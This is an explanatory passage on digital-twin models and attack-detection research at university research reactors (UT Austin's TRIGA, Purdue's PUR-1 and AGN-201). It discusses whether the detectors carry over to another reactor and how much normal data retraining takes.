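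The University of Texas at Austin has a web-based model of its TRIGA research reactor that predicts how rod movements will affect the chain reaction. The model is not synchronized with the reactor and sends nothing back to it. Most other university projects that Theos and colleagues review rely on simulated data or data that are not synchronized with a plant.

The published attack tests on data from a working reactor come mainly from PUR-1 and from one group of researchers. Running Purdue's detectors on AGN-201 data would show whether the method works on another reactor. The detectors would need retraining first, since the two reactors have different rods and instruments. Knowing how many hours of normal data the retraining took would help anyone planning a new reactor, which has no operating history.
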